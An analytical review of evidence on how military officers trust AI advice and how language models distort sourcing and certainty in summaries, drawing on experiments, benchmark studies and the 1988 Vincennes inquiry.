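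The aversion figures are much weaker. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have come with AI advice. The total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice was correct in about 258 of them, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. But many of those cadets must have been right from the start. If they did as well as they had in practice, their first answer was already correct in about 199 of the 258 rounds, and they refused good advice in roughly 30 of the other 59. This is only an estimate, since the real rounds were timed. Still, the near-identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are weak evidence on whether cadets and civilians are equally averse to good advice.

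The study also reports overall switching rates inconsistently. Its descriptive tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and it does not reconcile the two. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

By the figures in the text, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when their adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The public switched about equally often in all these conditions. *What is Human in Judgment?* interprets the cadets' pattern as well-calibrated trust. However, the researchers assigned right and wrong verdicts at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the one in training. The cadets were responding to a description, which is sensible if the description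 is true. This is a reason to show a model's test record on the screen and to remove it after an untested update.

### Did training make the difference?

The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful, but they accept that their study can't prove it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets differed from the comparison group in several other ways:

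- They were better at the task. The public's 52% in practice is barely better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing lose nothing by switching.
- 59% had a background in science or engineering, against 36% of the public, and 72% were men, against 43%.
- They all studied at one American institution, whereas the public sample came from nine countries.
- They answered three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar.

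After the statistical model adjusts for some of these differences, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than a comparable civilian's. But the index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience had almost no effect of its own. If West Point's training does work, it may be through something the index doesn't measure, such as practice in making decisions under pressure. An academy could find out whether its AI instruction works by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a year group one term early, then testing everyone before the other half starts.

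Horowitz and Kahn (2023), two of the three researchers behind the cadet experiment, did find an effect of AI background in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for those with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and those with more experience know its limits.

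The curve measures reliance rather than bias, because it counts switches the same way whether the advice was right or wrong. Its top end is based on few people, as only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The cadet study's model covers only wrong advice in the easier rounds, so the two results on AI background don't necessarily conflict.

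Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians could stand in for soldiers, since there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, which is a reason to doubt this.

Participants in the nine-country survey also judged machines and humans by different standards. They followed the human analyst most often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but were more willing to follow the AI when the adviser was still in training. A commander may therefore follow an unfinished model more readily than an inexperienced analyst, although nothing in the experiment made the unfinished model more accurate.

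### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who were much closer to high command. The survey, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate invented systems whose features vary independently. The effect of human control, for example, is the difference in average ratings between systems with it and systems without it. *Trust but verify*, a Modern War Institute article on Lushenko's research, lists nine such features, covering how forces use a system, what results it brings and who oversees it.

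Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions if its purpose was not lethal, if it was more precise and if humans kept some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and international oversight increased their trust. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) adds that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against an adversary of similar strength.

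But a survey of trust cannot show what an officer would do with a recommendation while on duty. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons they do not trust. Such an officer would express doubt in a questionnaire, even though the system's log would show that they had followed its advice.

### Labels with the evidence in view

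The advice in the aircraft task was only a verdict, whereas an Australian experiment showed labels on top of the video they described. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 81 trainee officers controlled a simulated remote weapon that protected a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, some had correct labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, and some had wrong ones.

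Neither correct nor wrong labels made a detectable difference. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit this finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see. That covers a rifle in plain view but not a warm patch of 24 points by 6. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. If each kind of label appeared in about a third of the 972 decisions, chance alone could produce a difference of five to eight percentage points, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. The result does suggest that a clear observation beside a model's label protects people from wrong labels.

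In the two experiments of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system to judge proposed strikes. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes this detail as three points of source data for each strike.

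The researchers found no automation bias, which is hard to reconcile with press reports of officers in Gaza approving targets within seconds. But they measured bias by comparing responses to human and machine advice, so a soldier who approved every bad strike, whoever recommended it, would show none. It is also unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement. More approvals are better only if the strikes were sound, and supporting details from the same system as the recommendation can persuade people without giving them independent evidence. The abstract does report more thoughtful evaluations, which would be a more important benefit than more approvals.

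The most important question for a display with sources one click away is whether people will open them when time is short, and neither experiment answers it. The Australian trainees had little time, but the video was already playing in front of them. Shereshevsky gives no figures on how often participants would have opened the extra information themselves, or on whether a deadline would have kept them from doing so.

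### Can most people really be following wrong advice?

These low rates seem to contradict Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), who write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60–80% of the time even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong.

Part of the difference may come from whether researchers count all final answers that match wrong advice or only the answers that people switched to match it. In the West Point comparison, the public switched to wrong advice in about 18% of the easier rounds where the AI was wrong. If their first answers were no better than during practice, another 48% of those rounds began with the same mistake the AI then made. About 66% of final answers would then match the wrong advice, well within the 60–80% range. The same calculation gives about 31% for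 the cadets. Both counts are legitimate, but only the switching rates, 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, measure how often the advice changed an answer.

Experiments that ask participants for an answer before showing them the machine's advice may understate how strongly the red launcher symbol influences a commander. Participants who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, whereas a commander who sees the symbol before any video has not yet formed a view of the vehicle.

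### Planning with machine recommendations

The best evidence in favor of showing commanders machine-generated conclusions directly comes from three US Air Force trials in 2025, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week trial, programmers from industry and the Air Force built planning software, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, used it in simulated battles.

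| Trial | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes; three options | About 8 seconds; ten options |
| DASH 3, September | Draw up whole courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under one minute; 97% workable with the best tools |

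In the first trial described in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers handled a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The software's errors were comparable to people's. Because everyone used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed.

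Accounts of the second trial give different figures. The eight seconds and ten options come from Major General Robert Claude, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as people, with similar accuracy. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to over 90%. Claude was more reserved and said that not all of the plans were workable. As an example, Claude described software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

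In the third trial, reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), fewer than half of the human plans were workable, compared with 97% of the best software's plans. A staff that takes 19 minutes to plan would not finish within the 12 minutes available for the strike on the farm road. If these results hold in the field, a commander who insists on a human plan will usually wait longer for a worse plan.

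These results call for caution, partly because the comparison sets the best software against typical human performance. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not report how many plans the figures cover, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Staff also simulated the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the trial did not fully test the weakness that Claude had described. In another trial, with officers from a theatre army staff, the US Army War College found language models unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine.

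A workable plan can also be aimed at the wrong object. In DASH 2, the software chose weapons for targets that somebody had already identified. On the farm road, the chance that all four claims behind the strike were true was about 66%. If 97% of plans are workable, the chance that the plan is workable and all four claims are true is about 64%. The trials support showing a recommended plan directly, but not hiding the doubt about the target.

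Checking the results also reduces the time saved. If an officer spends one minute on each of the ten options in DASH 2, checking takes ten of the sixteen minutes that the software saved. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At a minute each, reading the solutions to a single problem would take five hours. In practice, software has to rank them, and the commander sees only the top few. None of the official accounts includes how often operators accepted a bad recommendation, so the trials do not measure automation bias.

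### Stakes, fatigue, habit and rank

Shooting at the wrong aircraft in a survey has no real consequences, and the cadets earned their bonus for finishing, whether or not they were right. Real danger could make people more or less willing to follow a machine's advice. The Israeli participants became more suspicious of the machine as the expected harm to civilians rose. The War Zone describes a cockpit test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant, convinced that it would endanger the flight. On the other hand, Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because it lets them share the blame, and there is little blame to share in a simulation where nobody dies.

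The experiments hardly cover fatigue. The Australian trainees each watched about four minutes of video, and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, whereas a watch officer may look at the same map for 12 hours.

Participants also had no time to form habits. Their adviser was wrong about half the time, whereas a system that armed forces would buy might be wrong once in twenty or once in a hundred cases. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. Each mistake by a good classifier may therefore be more dangerous than one by a mediocre classifier. In DASH, a lieutenant who began the third trial as a sceptic said that working with plans that were "about 80% solutions" had increased their trust in the system. That trust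 may be justified, but two weeks is too short to see whether such a user stops looking for the other 20%. The aircraft task also leaves out errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

Rank is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. The cadets and trainees decided alone, and the senior officers in Lushenko's survey gave opinions rather than making decisions. In a headquarters, a captain may accept a label because a colonel already has, and Lushenko notes that people can come to trust AI by watching others use it. Procedures also affect how far people follow machine advice. In 2003, Patriot missile units relied on automatic settings by default. If a procedure requires staff to accept every label above 0.80, as the planning model at the farm road does, even an officer with no automation bias will forward wrong targets.

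## Tests of language models on sourcing, summarising and certainty

In those experiments, the machine's advice came as a label, a verdict or a plan. A language model writes prose, and can merge a drone report, a database entry and an intercepted message into one smooth paragraph. A commander reading it has even less chance of telling an observation from a guess.

### One stream of text

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Software joins the user's instructions and any source documents into a single sequence of tokens, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on both the text in the sequence and the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training to fit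 a large body of text. The calculation combines the two without recording how much each contributed.

Suppose a model receives the drone report from the farm road and writes, "At 02:14 a launcher with two missiles reached the farm and began preparing to fire." The time and the label "launcher" come from the report, and the claim that it began preparing to fire is the model's own inference. The two missiles appear in no source. The model may have added them only because launchers in its training text often carried two. Engineers call such invented content *hallucination*. The model produces copied, inferred and invented words by the same calculation and with equal fluency, so a reader who has only the sentence can't tell them apart.

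In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues measured this mixture in chatbot answers that drew on a web search. They analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 prompts through GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash. They split the answers into single claims and looked for support for each. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims rested on pages the search found but the answer did not cite. At least 15–20% had no support in any page, cited or not, and may have come from learned associations. These unsupported claims were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with 3.47 for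 claims that the adjacent citation supported.

### Does the source support the sentence?

Developers try to tie answers to documents with *retrieval-augmented generation*. Software cuts the documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to cite them. This gives the model better material to work from, but it generates footnote numbers the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a footnote can point to a source that doesn't exist or to a real one that doesn't support the sentence.

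Estimated rates of the first error vary. Amani and colleagues found that 1–2% of citations were invented, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026) reports a rate of 3–13% for web addresses. Software can catch many of these by trying the link or looking up the document number. The second error takes longer to find because somebody has to read the source.

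It is also much more common. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (May 2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on a set of 130 research questions and checked each citation in three steps. Six of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
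| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

An officer who checks a report by clicking a few links and skimming the pages would be satisfied with most of these models. The newer Opus did much worse than the older one, so staffs can't assume that an update improves sourcing.

The last column probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. A citation fails if the page contradicts the claim or leaves it uncertain, so a failed citation doesn't necessarily mean the claim is false. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may penalise reports that cite once per paragraph. The judge was a language model. The researchers, who work at the consultancy PwC, calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts.

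Citations became less reliable as the models did more research. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as web searches, 79% of its citations supported the claim. With ten calls the figure was 46%, and with 150 it was 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a report could look more thorough even though a smaller share of its citations supported its claims.

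*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examines where such errors arise in "deep research" systems, in which several model-driven programs called agents divide the work. Some search, others take notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, verbatim snippets from a single page lost essential context 3.8% of the time. When AI-Q summarised all the pages from a search, 62% of the sampled sentences had a mistake. MS-Agent, which used GPT-5 nano to summarise one page at a time, made mistakes in 0.9%. The systems run different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

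Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations rather than invented claims. Most errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the orchestrator, and about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. Missing citations still matter to a commander, because without them nobody can trace a statement back to a sensor.

### What a rewrite does to "possibly"

A summary can cite the right source and still be surer than the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes, each of which could also happen to a military report:

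- A number becomes a general claim. "Two of the three lorries carried missiles" turns into "lorries on this road carry missiles".
- The past becomes the present. "The vehicle stopped at the farm" turns into "vehicles stop at the farm".
- A finding becomes advice, as when "the vehicle resembles a launcher" turns into "strike the vehicle".

The models' summaries of medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing such a broad claim as summaries by experts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, tested in March 2025, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, whereas the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad claims more likely.

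Belem, Wu and colleagues (June 2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, examined certainty itself. Models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper sentences and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each rewrite with the original without being told which was which. The table shows how often the larger models changed the certainty, and how often they raised it:

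| Model | News: changed | News: raised | Radiology: changed | Radiology: raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Journalists' news articles about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, though this was not a controlled comparison. Contrary to the general pattern, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in news sentences twice as often as it raised it.

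Radiology is the closer parallel to a drone report, because an expert cautiously describes one particular case that an instrument recorded. The models changed radiology sentences less than scientific findings, but the changes built up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. A military report sent up from a battalion to a theatre headquarters could be summarised five times.

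These rates are rough because people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Agreement among the human raters was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the judging model matched the raters' average view better than a typical rater did.

The two studies had conflicting results on one possible remedy, setting the *temperature* to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token. Peters and Chin-Yee found that this setting cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%, and they suggest using low temperatures. Belem and colleagues found that it made models distort certainty more, mostly by overstating it. The studies tested different models and measured different things, so a staff would have to test the setting on its own model and reports.

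The wording of a hedge may also affect whether it survives when a text is shortened. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (September 2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, shortened transcripts mainly lost conversational hedges and kept most formal ones. If the same holds for military English, a radio operator's "sort of looks like a launcher" is more likely to lose its hedge than "likely a launcher". That would be another reason to use prescribed words of likelihood from the start.

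### When a model states a percentage

If staff ask a model how sure it is, the answer is more generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (September 2026) points out. Training teaches a model how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (July 2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score:

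Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%.

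The Brier score measures more than calibration. A model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21, worse than the honest guesser. Some of the five models might therefore be better calibrated than the comparison suggests. However, a perfectly calibrated model should not average more than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

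Stated probabilities can also rank answers usefully even if the numbers are off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After an audit, it attempted 87 of them. Its estimates had a ranking score (AUROC) of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A staff could use such estimates to decide which claims to check first, but not which to skip.

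Overconfidence in small models is a particular concern for units that have to run them on a laptop. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### Weak sources and lost caveats

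A good summary should also preserve the original's information about its sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026), Pradhan and Goley tested whether models detect a bad source when combining several. They gave six models a message thread containing conflicting estimates from four sources. In some versions, the dissenting source backed its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error of ±0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the true margin would be nearly 2 points.

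When the models reviewed that claim by itself, they identified the flaw in at least 95% of cases. In the thread, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the margin in its written reasoning in 15% of cases, but still endorsed the source in about two-thirds of those. A report might gain weight in the same way if it gave a launcher's position "to within 2 metres" when its source could not have measured it that precisely.

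Pradhan and Goley then added a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. They conclude that it produced general scepticism, because models that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less to valid ones. Their figures for GPT-5.4, however, show a more selective response. On a scale where 1 means the model fully adopted the source's estimate, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. But Qwen 32B gave impossible statistics more weight with the checklist than without it, and a real staff would not know in advance which flaws to list.

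Models can also count one source several times, as when one video is treated as three reports. *LaunderBench* (November 2026) illustrates this with a research agent that calls a founding date "widely documented across multiple sources", although every page traces back to one anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. The benchmark uses fictional claims, so models can't know the answers from training. It pairs them with well-sourced claims, so a model can't do well by doubting everything.

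Consumer chatbots have similar problems with caveats and attribution. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the 22 broadcasters involved, reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major factual errors in 20%. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that chatbots presented outdated information as current, and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The equivalent in a military summary would be dropping qualifiers such as "as of 02:14" or "in this valley only".

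None of these tests used military source grades such as B2. A first test would take little work, because a grade is a letter and a digit and ordinary software could count how many remain in a summary. A person would still have to check that each grade was attached to the right claim.

### An offline assistant for Brazilian analysts

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (September 2026) built an assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts. It runs without the internet because the analysts are not allowed to send classified images over outside networks. The assistant answers questions using the air force's manual on identifying radars, antennas and command posts. The software stores each passage with its page number, retrieves 20 candidate passages for each question, and passes at most five to the language model.

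The design can obscure where a statement came from before anyone asks a question. A small vision model writes captions for the manual's diagrams, and the software merges these captions with the surrounding text. An answer could then cite a page of official doctrine for a detail that appears only in a model-written caption. The software also records each passage's type, so the display could be designed to warn the analyst.

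In the pilot test, four analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas with the manual at hand. Three scored 10 and one scored 8. The assistant, running Qwen 2.5 14B, also scored 8. Dantas and colleagues describe this as matching the human score, but it matched only the lowest of the four. With so few questions, a score of 8 is compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%.

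The assistant took 7.1 minutes when it answered with only a letter, compared with an average of 26.5 minutes for the analysts. When it also gave the short justifications that Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. Llama 3.1 8B gave 7 correct answers without justifications and 5 with them, though its temperature setting also changed.

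The analysts rated only the work of writing a reconnaissance report by hand, giving it 6.0 out of 7 for mental demand and 5.0 for effort. They did not use the assistant or judge its answers, so the ratings show that the task is hard, but not that the assistant makes it easier or that analysts would catch its mistakes. The pilot also did not test questions about images, or whether the cited pages supported the answers. The researchers plan to test report writing with the assistant next.

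*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (July 2026), a survey, finds that researchers often treat drafting a report as if it were producing verified intelligence. In one evaluation it describes, models could draft structured text for the early stages of an analyst's work, but none produced an acceptable final report on complex questions such as who was behind an attack.

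### Remedies under test

*Sentence-level links* attach the exact source passage to each sentence. Hirsch and colleagues moved two systems towards this by giving the orchestrator raw snippets instead of another agent's notes and telling it not to use uncited information. The share of claims fully supported by their citations rose by only 5%. Even verbatim snippets lose essential context about 4–6% of the time, for instance when a snippet reads "launcher at the farm" but omits the next sentence, which dates this to last week.

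*Automated claim checking* uses a second model to compare each sentence with its source. The checker that Amani and colleagues used matched human judgements in 93% of cases. The one that Hirsch and colleagues used matched them in 76%, but it also had to name the type of error, which is harder. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sentences lack support and a checker is right about 93% of both supported and unsupported sentences. It flags 186 of the unsupported sentences and 56 of the supported ones. If staff delete everything it flags, 14 of the remaining 758 sentences lack support, which is fewer than 2%.

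That would be a large improvement, but a checker that overlooks the same errors as the writer will miss more of them. The checker also tests only whether the source supports the sentence, not whether the source is right. If the drone report contains the classifier's label, "A launcher reached the farm" passes the check even if the vehicle is a milk tanker.

*Instructions to preserve certainty* are the easiest remedy to apply. In tests by Belem and colleagues, a prompt that combined such an instruction with two others reduced the share of distorted news sentences from 64% to 42%, and of paraphrased findings from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced out, which improves the average but doesn't help a commander who reads a sentence that overstates certainty about a particular vehicle.

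Templates keep reported facts and inferences in separate fields. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (November 2026) tests a related design, in which agents pass on each claim with its source, evidence, history and support status. This reduced unsupported changes to claims as they moved between agents. The framework does not verify claims or block false ones, so a false claim can still arrive with a complete record.

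If a language model sorts the template's sentences into "reported" and "inferred", the sorting is itself a model-generated conclusion. It would be safer for conventional software to copy times, positions and source grades from the database into the "reported" field, and for the language model to write only in the "inferred" field. The two invented missiles could then appear only under "inferred". The classifier's "launcher, 0.87" would have to go there too, even though it comes from the same database as the time and position.

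## Official inquiries into failures before generative AI

People treated inferences as facts long before language models could do so. In three cases, official investigators had enough records to compare instrument readings and informants' reports with what decision-makers believed. A US warship shot down an airliner in 1988, US missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and a 2002 US intelligence estimate described Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

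### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later two missiles hit it. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks with other inputs and records them on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had Navy analysts read the tapes second by second. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets their results beside the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles:

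| Time (GMT) | Ship's recording | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | Mode III code 6760 only | Mode II code 1100; an F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, climbing | 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then descending |
| 06:53 | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, climbing | 7,700 feet at 15 miles |
| 06:54 | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

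The codes come from transponders, which answer radio challenges. Mode II is military, but any aircraft can answer in Mode III, and the control tower had assigned the airliner the Mode III code 6760. The Vincennes's identification supervisor selected the airliner on a console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved out to sea, but the device that displayed transponder replies stayed set to the area around the airport. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent code 1100, and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship.

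US intelligence associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. According to the investigation's timeline, the supervisor reported a "possible F-14". Within about a minute, another operator had typed "F-14" beside the airliner's track on the large screen, and the ship was reporting an inbound Iranian F-14 to its superiors.

The tag replaced an observation with a conclusion. The ship had briefly received a code. Attributing the code to this aircraft was an inference, and identifying the sender as an F-14 was a further inference. The tag showed neither the code nor the word "possible", and Aegis never attached the military code to the track. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that entering "F-14" into the system had created a "positive, authoritative identification".

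The airliner's track also had a misleading label from the start. Standing guidance required ships to mark all tracks from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the record contained the word "enemy" before anyone had evaluated the aircraft. Crist ordered the guidance corrected.

The error about altitude, by contrast, arose in spoken reports. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it on a small display at their own consoles. Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on spoken reports, which were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who relayed track information began calling out, and eventually shouting, that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the console directly in front of him, which would have shown that the airliner was climbing.

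The officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", explaining that the reports had come from people who had proved reliable. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit what they see to that expectation. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have confused range and altitude on the display, or may have called out only ranges, which were falling, and listeners took them for altitudes. One supervisor correctly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through it while falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

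A reused track number could have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides was using. A British ship then transmitted 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The friendly aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that crew members reported for the airliner. The similarity may be a coincidence. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131.

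### Would a better display have saved the flight?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. People had erred despite correct processed output, which is the reverse of automation bias. When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported them in those terms. But the officers' shared screen made the mistake easier, because it showed the wrong identification and left out the altitude that contradicted the reports.

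The senior officers who reviewed the US Department of Defense investigation disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 identification, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy that was approaching and ignoring warnings. The reasons Rogers gave for firing support both views, because they included the false code and the false descent as well as the unanswered warnings.

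The captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Aboard the Vincennes, one officer stood up and suggested that it was a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the suggestion.

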